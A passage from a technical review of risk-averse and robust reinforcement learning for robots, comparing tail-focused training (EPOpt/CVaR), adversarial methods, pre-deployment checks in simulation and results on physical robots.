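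The right ε also depends on the width of the source distribution because, as in the friction example, adding harmless values to a range dilutes the hard ones. If the hard values of one parameter fill a band of width h in a uniform range of width W, the tail coincides with that band at ε = h/W. Doubling W on the easy side then means halving ε, and doubling the batch to keep the same number of tail rollouts. Unsolvable models call for a larger ε, which has to stay well above their share of the ensemble. Even without a tail objective, too wide a distribution can produce a very conservative policy, as Koning (2024) warns in *Gradient based adversarial domain randomization*. It therefore makes sense to settle the ranges before tuning ε. One quadruped project waits to choose the risk level until the policy is on the robot, where an algorithm learns by trial which setting works best.

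### Training for the single worst case

As ε approaches 0, CVaR approaches the return in the worst model, but random sampling is a poor way to find that model. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) use gradients to search for it. In their method, M2TD3, a critic network predicts the future return from the state, the action and the simulator parameters. The critic's gradient can then be used to find small changes to the parameters that would lower the predicted return. Each update changes the policy to raise the prediction and the parameters to lower it.

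The predicted return may have several low points, so the software keeps five candidate worst cases and trains against whichever is currently worst. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst.

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with ordinary domain randomization on 19 simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return in 13 tasks, and randomization had the higher average return in 13. For a four-legged robot with two varying parameters, M2TD3 had a worst case of 4,130, compared with 1,640 for randomization, and an average of 5,440, compared with 6,320. Many engineers would accept that trade-off. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, M2TD3's average was a third lower than randomization's (3,890 against 5,930), and its worst case was no better (3,140 against 3,190). The researchers suggest that worst-case optimization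 is less stable. They also tried a softened version meant to improve the average, but it did so in only nine of the 19 tasks.

Another method in the comparison assumes that the worst parameters can change at every time step. When both used the same learning algorithm, this method had a lower worst-case return than the paper's approach in 17 of the 19 tasks. This supports the earlier objection to applying a risk measure at every transition.

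These tests had no EPOpt baseline, so they do not show how CVaR would have compared. M2TD3 also has the same weakness as max-min design in robust control, which is that it ignores how probable each setting is.

### Training against an adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the CVaR objective but argue that nobody can list every parameter that might differ on the real robot, so they treat modelling errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the foot that opposes its motion. Their method, RARL, trains a second network, the adversary, to apply such forces. On the hopper, the adversary pushes the foot and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between improving the policy with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the policy fixed.

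The limit on the adversary's force takes the place of ε. A stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile, but no formula converts a force into a fraction of cases. An adversary that is too strong makes learning unstable or the task impossible. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, and in four tasks RARL had a higher mean return than ordinary training even when nothing pushed the robot. But ordinary training used a single simulator, so the experiment does not compare training against an adversary with training on an ensemble.

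Tanabe and colleagues adapted RARL so that the adversary chose simulator parameters, but it performed poorly. On a two-legged walker, its average return was 150, compared with 3,590 for domain randomization and 2,030 for their own approach with the same learning algorithm. They attribute this to the alternating updates, which can move away from the solution even in a simple game. Suppose the policy chooses x to maximize y² − x² + 3xy and the adversary chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. The policy's best reply to any y is x = 1.5y, and the adversary's best reply to any x is y = −1.5x. Starting from y = 1, the replies are x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.375, and so on, moving further from zero each time.

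A second problem is that a strong adversary keeps knocking the robot over, which leaves little useful behaviour to learn from. EPOpt has the same difficulty when training starts at a small ε. To address the problem in adversarial training, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, penalize the adversary when the robot is in a risky state, such as when its torso is too low. On a simulated walker, this gave much higher returns than having the adversary attack harder in those states.

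They then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. Policies trained with their method earned a return of 300 on the walker, compared with 258 for RARL, and 310 on the half-cheetah, compared with 268. On the hopper, the returns were 190 and 153, but the standard deviation over five runs was 191, so that difference means little. The method also changes how the critics learn, and both changes contributed to the gains. EPOpt was not a baseline here either.

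### Keeping more of the ensemble

Three other methods keep EPOpt's ensemble but change which models count and by how much, and all three have been compared with EPOpt.

**MRPO.** Jiang and colleagues prove that the worst-case return is at least the mean return minus two penalties, one for how much the worst model differs from the others and one for the size of the policy update. Their practical algorithm, MRPO, gives each sampled model a score:

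score = return − κ × distance from the worst model

Each model's score is its return minus κ times the distance between its parameter values and those of the worst model. Training keeps the models that score at least as high as the worst one. Suppose the worst model returns 500 and κ = 30. A model that returns 900 at a distance of 10 scores 600 and stays in, while one that returns 900 at a distance of 20 scores 300 and drops out. At κ = 0 every model stays in. The experiments used the worst tenth of the models as the reference, because a single worst model often did not represent the other bad ones.

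Jiang and colleagues compared MRPO with uniform domain randomization and their own implementation of EPOpt, over four random seeds. Each cell gives the average return, then the average over the worst tenth:

| Task | Randomization | EPOpt | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 | 2,065 / 1,878 |
| Hopper | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 | 2,257 / 2,048 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 | 2,537 / 2,167 |
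| Inverted pendulum | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 | 929 / 351 |
| Double pendulum | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 | 9,185 / 5,137 |
| Cart-pole | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 | 999 / 988 |

MRPO beat EPOpt on both measures in every task except the double pendulum.

**UOR-RL.** In this method, the user decides how much each part of the ranking counts. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, rank the models by return from x = 0 for the worst to x = 1 for the best, and weight them by

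W(x) = (k + 1)(1 − x)^k

At k = 0 all models count equally. At k = 1 the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst model to 0 for the best. At k = 21 the worst tenth receives about 90 per cent of the weight. These smooth weights leave good rollouts some influence, whereas CVaR's weights drop from 1/ε to zero at rank ε.

The main version of UOR-RL divides the parameter range into blocks and runs the policy at one parameter setting from each block. This is practical for the two parameters varied in the experiments, but the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten divisions per parameter give 100 blocks for two parameters and a million for six.

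The tests used six tasks and six seeds. The cells again give the average and the worst tenth, which for UOR-RL are its results at k = 0 and k = 21:

| Task | Randomization | EPOpt | MRPO | UOR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | 16.5 / −0.8 | 17.8 / −0.1 | 17.6 / −3.7 | 20.0 / 3.8 |
| Hopper | 1,768 / 442 | 1,455 / 664 | 1,940 / 678 | 2,007 / 824 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,428 / 1,895 | 2,555 / 2,132 | 2,652 / 2,523 | 2,910 / 2,497 |
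| Humanoid | 71 / 8 | 82 / 10 | 100 / 35 | 105 / 35 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 2,272 / 2,163 | 2,328 / 2,192 | 2,295 / 2,187 | 3,393 / 3,132 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,159 / 461 | 1,160 / 360 | 1,268 / 515 | 1,403 / 624 |

UOR-RL beat EPOpt on both measures in all six tasks, but the weights cannot explain the whole lead. At k = 0 it optimizes the plain average, as ordinary randomization does, yet its average return was still higher than that of randomization with normally distributed parameters, the kind of distribution used in the tests. The largest gap was 44 per cent, on the humanoid. Something else in the method must help, perhaps its even coverage of the parameter range.

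**RAPO.** *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) multiplies each model's probability by exp(−βh), where h is the policy's estimated value in that model. At β = 0.02, a model whose value is 50 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The software sets β so that the new distribution has a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one. For comparison, CVaR at ε = 0.1 gives a divergence of log 10, about 2.3. RAPO also applies a similar exponential weighting to the possible next states at every time step, which makes the policy pessimistic about single transitions as well as whole models.

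The hardest test was a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. Outside the training range, the load was at least twice as heavy and the cable at least twice as long as any in training, and the random disturbances could be twice as strong.

| Method | Crashes | Error in training conditions (cm) | Error outside them (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 9.1 | 13.9 |
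| Domain randomization | 12% | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 25% | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| Single simulator | 40% | 7.5 | 18.2 |

The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes methods that crash often look better than they are. The crash rates are also less exact than they look, because Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but neither 12 nor 16 per cent of 20 is a whole number. RAPO still leads by a large margin on both measures, although it needs more computation per step.

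### Is training on the tail too conservative?

Jiang and colleagues say that EPOpt improves worst-case performance but lowers the average, and Kim and Sreenath call it conservative on a simulated walker. If they are right, EPOpt should perform worse than ordinary randomization on average and better in the worst cases.

The MRPO and UOR-RL experiments include 12 comparisons between EPOpt and uniform randomization, and only three show that pattern: both hoppers and the inverted pendulum. EPOpt had a better average and a better tail in five comparisons, and was worse on both in three (Jiang and colleagues' walker, half-cheetah and cart-pole). On the other walker, the averages were equal and EPOpt's tail was worse.

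Perfect optimization could not produce most of these results. If training and testing used the same distribution, a perfectly optimized policy would do at least as well as any other on the measure it was trained for, whether the average or the tail. Some of the mismatch comes from noise, since EPOpt's average of 1,455 on the second hopper has a standard deviation of 675 across seeds. You et al. also tested on a different distribution from the uniform one. But when a policy trains on the worst tenth and then does 37 per cent worse on it, as on Jiang et al.'s walker, the problem is failed training rather than too much caution.

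The experimental conditions may explain this. Jiang and colleagues varied the walker's friction from 0.2 to 2.5, while You and colleagues tested theirs from 0.5 to 1.1, so the tail in Jiang's experiment probably contained much harder models. That tail also held only ten rollouts per update, and the main text of Jiang's paper does not describe a warm-up at ε = 1, which Rajeswaran and colleagues had found necessary for stable learning.

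The criticism that these methods are too conservative is more justified for the quadrotor. EPOpt's error was 17 per cent larger than that of ordinary randomization in training conditions and only slightly smaller outside them, with no fewer crashes. The criticism also applies to M2TD3, which more often gave up average return for a better worst case. On EPOpt's original hopper, the same trade-off lowered average return by 5 per cent and removed about three-quarters of the falls, which is worthwhile for any robot that breaks when it falls.

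To find out whether a tail-trained policy has a lower average because it is cautious or because training failed, engineers can also train a policy at ε = 1 and compare the two on the worst tenth of models. If the tail-trained policy does no better on those models, trying a larger batch, a longer warm-up or a larger ε is better than accepting the lower average as necessary for safety.

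## Checking a policy in simulation before it goes on the robot

A policy's training return tends to overstate how well it will do elsewhere, even in other simulators from the same ensemble. Before risking a robot, engineers can test the policy on newly drawn simulators, on settings beyond the training range, and in a different physics engine. The same tests can help them choose among several trained policies.

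### Why the training score is too high

Suppose training uses a fixed set of n simulators, with parameters ξ₁ to ξₙ drawn from the source distribution. It then maximizes the sample average

Ĵ(θ) = (1/n) [ J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ) ]

instead of J(θ), the average over the whole distribution. For a policy chosen in advance, Ĵ(θ) is correct on average. The highest score in the sample is not. Let θ* be the best policy for the whole distribution. In any sample, the maximum of Ĵ is at least Ĵ(θ*), because θ* is one of the policies that training could have picked. Averaging over all possible samples gives

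E[ max Ĵ(θ) ] ≥ E[ Ĵ(θ*) ] = J(θ*) = max J(θ)

The left side minus the right side is the *simulation optimization bias*. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) derives this bias and shows that, on average, it never grows as n increases.

In the paper's illustration, a catapult throws a passenger straight up on either Mars or Venus. The passenger does not know which planet it is, wants to go as low as possible, and can choose only the spring's extension θ. The height is k(θ − x)² / (2mg), where the passenger's mass m is 1 kilogram and the stiffness k, the spring's pre-extension x and gravity g depend on the planet. An extension of 0.5 metres gives no throw on Mars, and 1.5 metres gives none on Venus. The probability that the planet is Venus is 0.7. With the paper's values, an extension of 1.245 metres gives the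 lowest average height, 30.14 metres.

A sample of 30 draws should contain 21 from Venus but often contains a few more or fewer. The table compares the best compromise with an extension fitted to the sample:

| Venus draws out of 30 | Height in the sample at 1.245 m | Height in the sample at the fitted extension |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36.5 m | 35.2 m |
| 24 | 23.7 m | 22.5 m |
| Average of the two | 30.1 m | 28.8 m |

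With a fixed extension, the errors from lucky and unlucky samples cancel out. Fitting the extension to each sample lowers the height in both cases, so the errors no longer cancel. Over all samples of 30, the fitted extension scores 29.23 metres on average in training. This is 0.91 metres better than any extension can achieve on the whole distribution, and that difference is the bias. The fitted extension's true average is about 31.05 metres, which is worse than the best compromise. The passenger therefore goes about 1.8 metres higher on average than the training score, a gap of twice the bias. With 300 draws, the bias would be about 0.09 metres.

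The inequality also holds for CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR as the maximum over z of z − E[ max(z − R, 0) ] / ε, so training fits one more number, z, to the sample.

EPOpt draws 240 new simulators in every iteration, which makes it harder for the policy to overfit to any particular set. But if engineers keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the highest score, that score is biased upward. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 100. The highest score will then be about 187 too high on average. Tail scores are especially prone to this bias because, at ε = 0.1, each is calculated from only 24 rollouts.

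### SPOTA: comparing a policy with newly trained ones

Engineers cannot calculate the bias directly, because they do not know the best policy. Muratore and colleagues instead train other policies and measure how much better those do. Their procedure is called SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), and each round has five steps:

1. Draw a set of simulators, five in the first round, and train a candidate policy on them with PPO.
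2. Draw a new set, a single simulator in the first round, and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate's weights. Repeat this until there are 20 reference policies.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators on which that reference policy trained, using the same starting states and sensor noise. Record the gap, which is the reference policy's return minus the candidate's.
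4. If a gap is negative, look for a better policy among the other references. If there is none, set the gap to zero.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean gap. Stop if it is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise enlarge both sets of simulators and start another round.

The reference policies have an advantage in step 3, because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If optimization were perfect, the expected gap would be

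E[ gap ] = [ max J(θ) − J(candidate) ] + simulation optimization bias

where the bias is the one for a reference set of that size. Neither term can be negative, so a small expected gap means that both are small.

To compute the bound, the software resamples the recorded gaps with replacement 1,000 times and takes the mean of each resample. The bound is twice the original mean minus the 5th percentile of the resampled means. If the mean gap is 40 and that percentile is 32, the bound is 2 × 40 − 32 = 48. Muratore and colleagues set the threshold at 50 for a plate that balances a ball and at 60 for a cart that balances a pole, and later ran the policies on both devices. The reward is at most 1 per time step, and episodes last up to 2,000 steps for the plate and 2,500 for the cart. The final bounds were 46.4 for the plate and 55.1 for the cart.

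A low bound limits only the average shortfall over the distribution, with roughly 95 per cent confidence, and the shortfall on one robot can be much larger. SPOTA also stops the first time a candidate passes, so each extra round gives another candidate a chance to pass by luck.

A bad candidate can pass the test if the optimizer is weak. Every reference policy starts as a copy of the candidate, so an optimizer that made no progress would produce gaps of zero. Muratore and colleagues call the optimizer's reliability the method's most notable limitation.

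The check also takes a lot of computation. Each round trains 21 policies, and with these settings only a fifth of the simulated training data goes into the policy that engineers will use. For a policy trained on CVaR, they would want to measure the gap in tail averages instead of mean returns, which would take reference sets of far more than one or two simulators.

Finally, SPOTA assumes that the source distribution covers the target domain. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real system, and that the assessment therefore depends heavily on how well the simulator can model the real world.

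### What 240 successes show

A cheaper test requires no further training. Engineers freeze the policy, draw 240 new parameter settings from the source distribution, run one episode in each and count the failures. If the policy fails in a fraction p of cases, it succeeds in all 240 with probability (1 − p)^240. This probability falls to 5 per cent at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 0.012

If the policy succeeds in all 240 trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 1.2 per cent of the simulator distribution. One failure raises this limit to 2.0 per cent, and five raise it to 4.3 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

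This is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to certify policies without inspecting their internals. The interval is exact for any number of episodes, provided they are independent draws from the same distribution. Ten episodes in each of 24 models are not independent draws. If the policy passes in all 24 models, the upper limit on the share of models in which it fails is 11.7 per cent. With one episode per model, p reflects both bad parameters and bad luck, as the pooled CVaR does.

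The test models also have to be new. If engineers change the training after seeing the failures, they need another 240 models for the next test. They need new models as well if they test many policies and keep one that passes, because a policy can pass by chance. If 20 policies each fail in 1.24 per cent of cases and engineers test each on its own set of models, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

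A failure rate of 1.2 per cent is less reassuring for a policy trained on the tail, because the failures could all fall in the worst tenth of models, which training at ε = 0.1 was meant to improve. The policy would then fail in about one in eight of those models.

The test gives no information about models outside the distribution, such as one with a floor friction of 0.3 when the range starts at 0.5. Even within the distribution, a robot whose parameters lie in the failing 1.2 per cent may fail in every episode.

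### New samples from the training range

Even within the training range, new samples can change which policy looks better. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated quadrotor, one with fixed parameters and one for which the software rescaled the mass, inertia and motor time constants by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 every ten episodes.

| Policy | Reward in training | Reward over 1,000 randomized episodes |
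|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 428 | 440 |
| Randomized parameters | 398 | 643 |

An engineer who relied on the training scores would have chosen the wrong policy for the randomized conditions. The training scores were not too high here, since both policies did better in the test. This may be because training rewards often include exploration noise and episodes from before the policy had finished learning. Those effects can hide the optimization bias, and they are another reason to score a frozen policy separately.

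The test reports mean rewards. Engineers who trained on CVaR should also average the worst ε of the new episodes.

### Sweeps and grids beyond the range

Engineers can find out where a policy starts to fail by systematically varying the simulator's parameters beyond the limits used in training. Muratore and colleagues changed one parameter at a time and ran 360 episodes at each value. Policies from SPOTA and from EPOpt (at ε = 0.2) kept their performance over a wider range of masses, friction values and delays than a policy trained in a single simulator. The EPOpt policy had a somewhat lower return at the nominal settings but did better in hard ones such as low friction, which is the trade-off its objective is designed to produce. All the policies were equally insensitive to the radius of a motor gear, which suggests that this parameter did not need randomizing.

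Changing one parameter at a time misses failures that occur only when two parameters have bad values together. A full grid includes those combinations but quickly becomes too large as parameters are added, as the blocks in UOR-RL do. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reduces the work by concentrating its samples of friction, mass and other parameters near the boundary between success and failure. It maps the whole boundary instead of searching for the single worst case.

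The size of a disturbance can be one axis of the grid. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) tested a humanoid that has to stand up from five starting poses under a sideways force of up to 500 newtons. With no force, it always recovered. At 200 newtons, it recovered more than half the time from standing or squatting. From lying on its back or sitting, its recovery rate fell below 25 per cent once the force exceeded 100 newtons. A success rate averaged over the grid would have hidden this difference and would have depended on how many large forces the researchers included.

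### A second simulator

All the tests so far can be run in the training simulator, so they can miss errors in its equations. *Sim-to-sim testing* runs the finished policy in another physics engine, which models contact and joints differently. In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained in the simulator IsaacGym imitated its target motions successfully in every test there, but in only 32 per cent of tests in IsaacSim. A policy trained in a third simulator, Genesis, succeeded in 72 per cent of tests in IsaacSim and 4 per cent in IsaacGym.

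Sometimes a policy fails in a second simulator because of a single default value in the first. *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged robots, notes that Isaac Gym sets the rotational inertia of the motors to zero unless the user changes it, and that this causes failure in the simulator MuJoCo. Varying friction and mass in Isaac Gym would not have exposed the problem.

A policy that fails in the second simulator may still work on the robot, because the second simulator has its own errors. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) found that a four-legged robot's heading oscillated in Isaac Gym, while its feet slowly slid in MuJoCo even when it stood still. Changing MuJoCo's friction settings reduced the sliding and the tracking error, but the study attributes the improvement to unrealistic grip rather than a robust policy. Engineers therefore learn little about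 a policy by adjusting the second simulator until the policy passes.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a policy in the simulator Isaac Lab to steer a small two-hulled boat over floating waste. To compare a second simulator, Gazebo, with reality, they ran 210 trials in Gazebo and then 210 matching trials on the water. Each set covered 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, such as a weak thruster or an off-centre load.

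The boat's microcontroller limits how fast the thruster command can change, so switching from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. A policy trained without this limit reached 14 of 15 targets in Gazebo and 11 of 15 on the water. In both places the boat swung from side to side, turning about 2.2 radians more than necessary, compared with 0.2 for a policy trained with the limit. Gazebo therefore predicted the kind of failure well but underestimated how often the boat would miss.

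Gazebo included the limit on the signal to the motor controllers only because the researchers already knew about it. They had measured the signal after preliminary experiments revealed a mismatch, then programmed the same limit into Gazebo. The two simulators also shared the measured thrust curve and the water resistance coefficients, so an error in those numbers would have affected both. With an off-centre load, the real boat used 15 per cent more control effort than the simulated one. A second simulator checks the parts that its developers built independently, but it can't reveal an effect missing from both simulators.

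Current practice can involve more than two engines. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes running humanoid policies in MuJoCo and then in Webots before deploying them on the robot, and using any failures to revise the randomization ranges and simulator settings. This is sensible, but after a few revisions the second simulator is effectively part of training, so success in it is weaker evidence that the policy will transfer.

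### Choosing among converged policies

Once the training reward levels off, it keeps fluctuating, and a long run leaves many checkpoints with similar scores. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, observe that researchers usually pick one by trial and error. They propose ranking the checkpoints by a pessimistic score. They run each policy in a simulator and record q, the distribution of the states it visits, described by their rewards. The score is the lowest mean reward under any distribution ρ that is close enough to q:

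minimize Σ ρ(s) r(s), subject to Σ ρ(s)² / q(s) − 1 ≤ k

k limits how far ρ may move from q, and the constraint also keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence below k. This resembles the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary reweights the simulator ensemble. The reweighting that produces CVaR at tail level ε requires k to be at least 1/ε − 1, or 9 at ε = 0.1. But here the adversary reweights single moments within episodes, so a policy can score well without ever having been run with a different friction value.

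For small k, the score equals the mean reward minus √k times the reward's standard deviation. With k = 0.25, a policy whose reward per step has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20 scores 0.70. A steadier policy with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores higher, at 0.755.

Khor and Weng tested the idea on a Unitree G1 humanoid, using rank correlation to compare each predicted ranking of the policies with their ranking on the robot. A value of 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse. Thirteen policies stepped in place. Another five walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, which the simulator replaced with random pushes to the feet.

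| Test on the robot | Ordinary simulated score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 13 policies stepping in place | below 0.25 | up to 0.55 |
| 5 policies on rough ground, general reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 policies on rough ground, stability reward | −0.3 | up to 0.9 |

The ranking of the 13 policies by training reward correlated negatively with their ranking on the robot. Scores under an adversary trained to push the robot also stayed below 0.25.

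The pessimistic score never did worse than the ordinary one, but the evidence is weak. About 4 per cent of random orderings of five policies have a correlation of at least 0.9, and about 3 per cent of random orderings of 13 have one of at least 0.55. The best figures also come from values of k identified after the robot tests, and Khor and Weng leave open how to choose k beforehand.

They also offer a proof that the pessimistic score ranks policies at least as reliably as the ordinary score for every k, but this cannot be true in general. If the simulator were perfect, the policy with a mean of 0.80 would be the better one, so the ordinary score would rank the two correctly and the pessimistic score would reverse them. Pessimism helps when a policy's variability in simulation is a sign of trouble on the robot, which is plausible for walking but needs checking for each task.

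Averaging over an ensemble is another way to make selection less dependent on one simulator. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose among 25 to 30 reward settings for training a simulated hopper and walker. They estimated mass, friction and damping from recorded episodes, then selected settings using either the single best-fitting simulator or the average over 12 simulators fitted to resampled data. The ensemble raised the mean success score by 0.005 to 0.023 in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The benefit was larger in the bad cases. For the hopper with 20 recorded episodes, the 10th percentile of the score was 0.76 with the single simulator and 0.93 with the ensemble. The true system was another simulation with the same equations, so the study covers only uncertainty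 about parameters.

Simulation can rank policies accurately when it closely matches the test scene. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt a robot arm's real workspace in simulation and compared three policies on each of two tasks. The simulated ranking matched the real one on both tasks, although simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. This result is encouraging, but three policies per task are far too few to prove that such rankings are reliable.

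Most engineers will want some hardware trials before they commit to a policy. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) uses simulation to shortlist policies, then picks the one that performs best on the real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to obtain a confidence interval for real performance, which simulated success rates alone cannot provide. According to *Physical AI*, combining trials this way reduces the number of hardware trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent.

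## What happened on real robots

The EPOpt paper (Rajeswaran et al.) includes no experiments on physical robots. The hardware evidence comes from other studies. Most of these used a different algorithm or risk measure, and few isolate the effect of the tail objective.

To isolate the effect of the tail objective, researchers need to train two policies on the same simulator ensemble, one for the average return and one for the tail, and run both on the robot. A policy trained in a single simulator is a poor substitute for the average-return policy. On the simulated hopper, training for the average return over the ensemble nearly doubled the mean return compared with training in a single simulator. A tail-trained policy could therefore beat a single-simulator policy on hardware even if the tail objective added nothing.

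### EPOpt on a ball balancer and a cart-pole

Muratore and colleagues ran EPOpt on two laboratory machines. The ball balancer is a plate that two servo motors tilt so that a ball rolls to the centre and stays there. The cart-pole is a motorized cart that moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. For each machine they compared three kinds of training:

- EPOpt at ε = 0.2, with PPO in place of the original TRPO.
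- SPOTA, their own method, which maximizes the average return over an ensemble and tests each candidate against newly trained rivals.
- PPO in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values.

The software built broad ensembles by varying 21 parameters of the ball balancer and 13 of the cart-pole, including the delay before a command takes effect, which reached 60 milliseconds on the ball balancer. It also varied gravity, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Gravity in a laboratory is known much more precisely than that, so a tail objective may train the policy partly on impossible cases.

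On the ball balancer, a separate controller placed the ball at one of eight points around the centre, and the policy then took over for four seconds. Each policy had five attempts from each point, 40 in all. On the cart-pole, another controller swung the pole up, and the policy then had to keep it upright for eight seconds, longer than any training episode. Each policy had ten attempts.

The single-simulator policies solved both tasks in simulation. On hardware, they failed in 38 of 40 ball-balancer trials and all ten cart-pole trials, while the policies from EPOpt and SPOTA worked in most cases. Muratore and colleagues think friction between the ball and plate may explain the failures on the ball balancer. On the cart-pole, the gap between simulation and reality was larger for every policy. They attribute this to unmodelled effects where the cart's gear meets the rail, such as heavy wear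 of the plastic gear wheel.

These results are good evidence for randomization on these two machines, although a better single simulator might also have worked, as it did for Xie and colleagues' Laikago robot. They are not evidence for the tail objective, because the experiments did not include EPOpt at ε = 1, which would have used the same ensemble and updates without restricting training to the worst cases. Muratore and colleagues discuss the hardware results of EPOpt and SPOTA together and do not say that either did better. Even a clear difference between them would be hard to interpret, because SPOTA also has its own rule for rejecting candidates and deciding when to stop.

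### Pushing a cylinder with the wrong mass

Rajeswaran also co-authored a hardware study of ensembles, *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation* (Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues, 2018), which used three Phantom robots as fingers to push a cylinder to a target position without gripping it. The task is sensitive to modelling errors because the robots are light, fast and directly torque-controlled, and the fingers repeatedly make and break contact. The policy was a linear rule that turned 36 inputs into nine motor torques, and it trained in less than three minutes on four computers.

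The researchers first fitted the simulator to recordings from the robots. They then trained one policy with the cylinder's true mass, 0.34 kilograms, and another with a mass of 0.4 kilograms, which was deliberately wrong. A third policy trained on an ensemble, with masses drawn from a normal distribution centred on the wrong value. In the test, the target spiralled outwards to a radius of 4 centimetres and then moved once around a circle. The table gives the average distance between the cylinder and the moving target over ten runs, with the true mass in both the simulator and the laboratory:

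| Mass in training | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg (true) | 2.10 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.40 kg | 2.65 cm | 3.40 cm |
| Mean 0.40 kg, standard deviation 0.03 kg | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

The cylinder lags behind the target, so some distance between them is unavoidable. Training with the wrong mass added 1.07 centimetres to that distance on hardware, and the policy sometimes lost the cylinder. Training on the ensemble removed about four-fifths of the extra error, although the ensemble's average mass was just as wrong. Training with the correct mass still worked best, which agrees with Rizvi and Tomar's later pendulum experiment.

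Lowrey and colleagues maximized the average reward, so this study does not test a tail objective either, but we can use its numbers to estimate what such an objective might have done. The true mass was two standard deviations below the centre of the ensemble, and only about 2 per cent of the sampled cylinders were as light or lighter. If light cylinders are the hard ones, the tail at ε = 0.1 would contain the lightest tenth, with an average mass of about 0.347 kilograms, and training would concentrate almost exactly on the real cylinder. If heavy cylinders are harder, the tail would have an average mass of about 0.453 kilograms, which is further from the true mass than the original mistaken value. The benefit of training on the tail therefore depends on whether the real robot is one of the hard cases.

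Lowrey and colleagues suggest a different use for ensembles, which is to train a policy that tolerates a wrong model and is therefore safe enough to collect data on the robot. They suggest using that data to correct the model, and name EPOpt's reweighting of the source distribution as a natural next step.

### A quadruped trained on the lower half of its returns

Shi and colleagues ran a policy trained on CVaR at ε = 0.5 on an Aliengo, a four-legged robot weighing about 21 kilograms. They show the robot recovering its balance after a push and after missing a step. They mention many other experiments, but don't report the number of trials, a success rate or results for a competing policy. The hardware tests therefore show that a policy trained this way can make a real robot walk, but not that CVaR made the policy more robust.

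The quantitative comparisons come from simulation. The simulated robot carried a 2-kilogram ball rolling in a container on its back and stayed up for 96 per cent of the episode on flat ground, compared with 54 per cent for ordinary PPO. When it walked off a 40-centimetre platform, it landed successfully 93 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for PPO. From 45 centimetres, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time and PPO 14 per cent. PPO trained with wider randomization scored 23 per cent with the ball and 21 per cent from the 40-centimetre platform, so wider ranges alone did not produce the same robustness.

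The ordinary PPO baseline used the same randomization ranges and sensor noise as the CVaR policy, but Shi and colleagues do not say whether the baselines also received the rare, large penalties. Even in simulation, the improvement may therefore come partly from those penalties.

### Maximizing the mean with a constraint on CVaR

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, by Zeng and Dixit, has the most informative hardware comparison. Their method keeps the average return as the objective and adds a lower limit β on CVaR:

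maximize E[ R ], subject to CVaR(ε) ≥ β

To handle the constraint, the software maximizes E[ R ] + λ (CVaR(ε) − β), where λ is a weight that rises while CVaR is below β and falls while it is above. In the basic policy gradient, each rollout then has the weight

R − (λ/ε) × max(z − R, 0)

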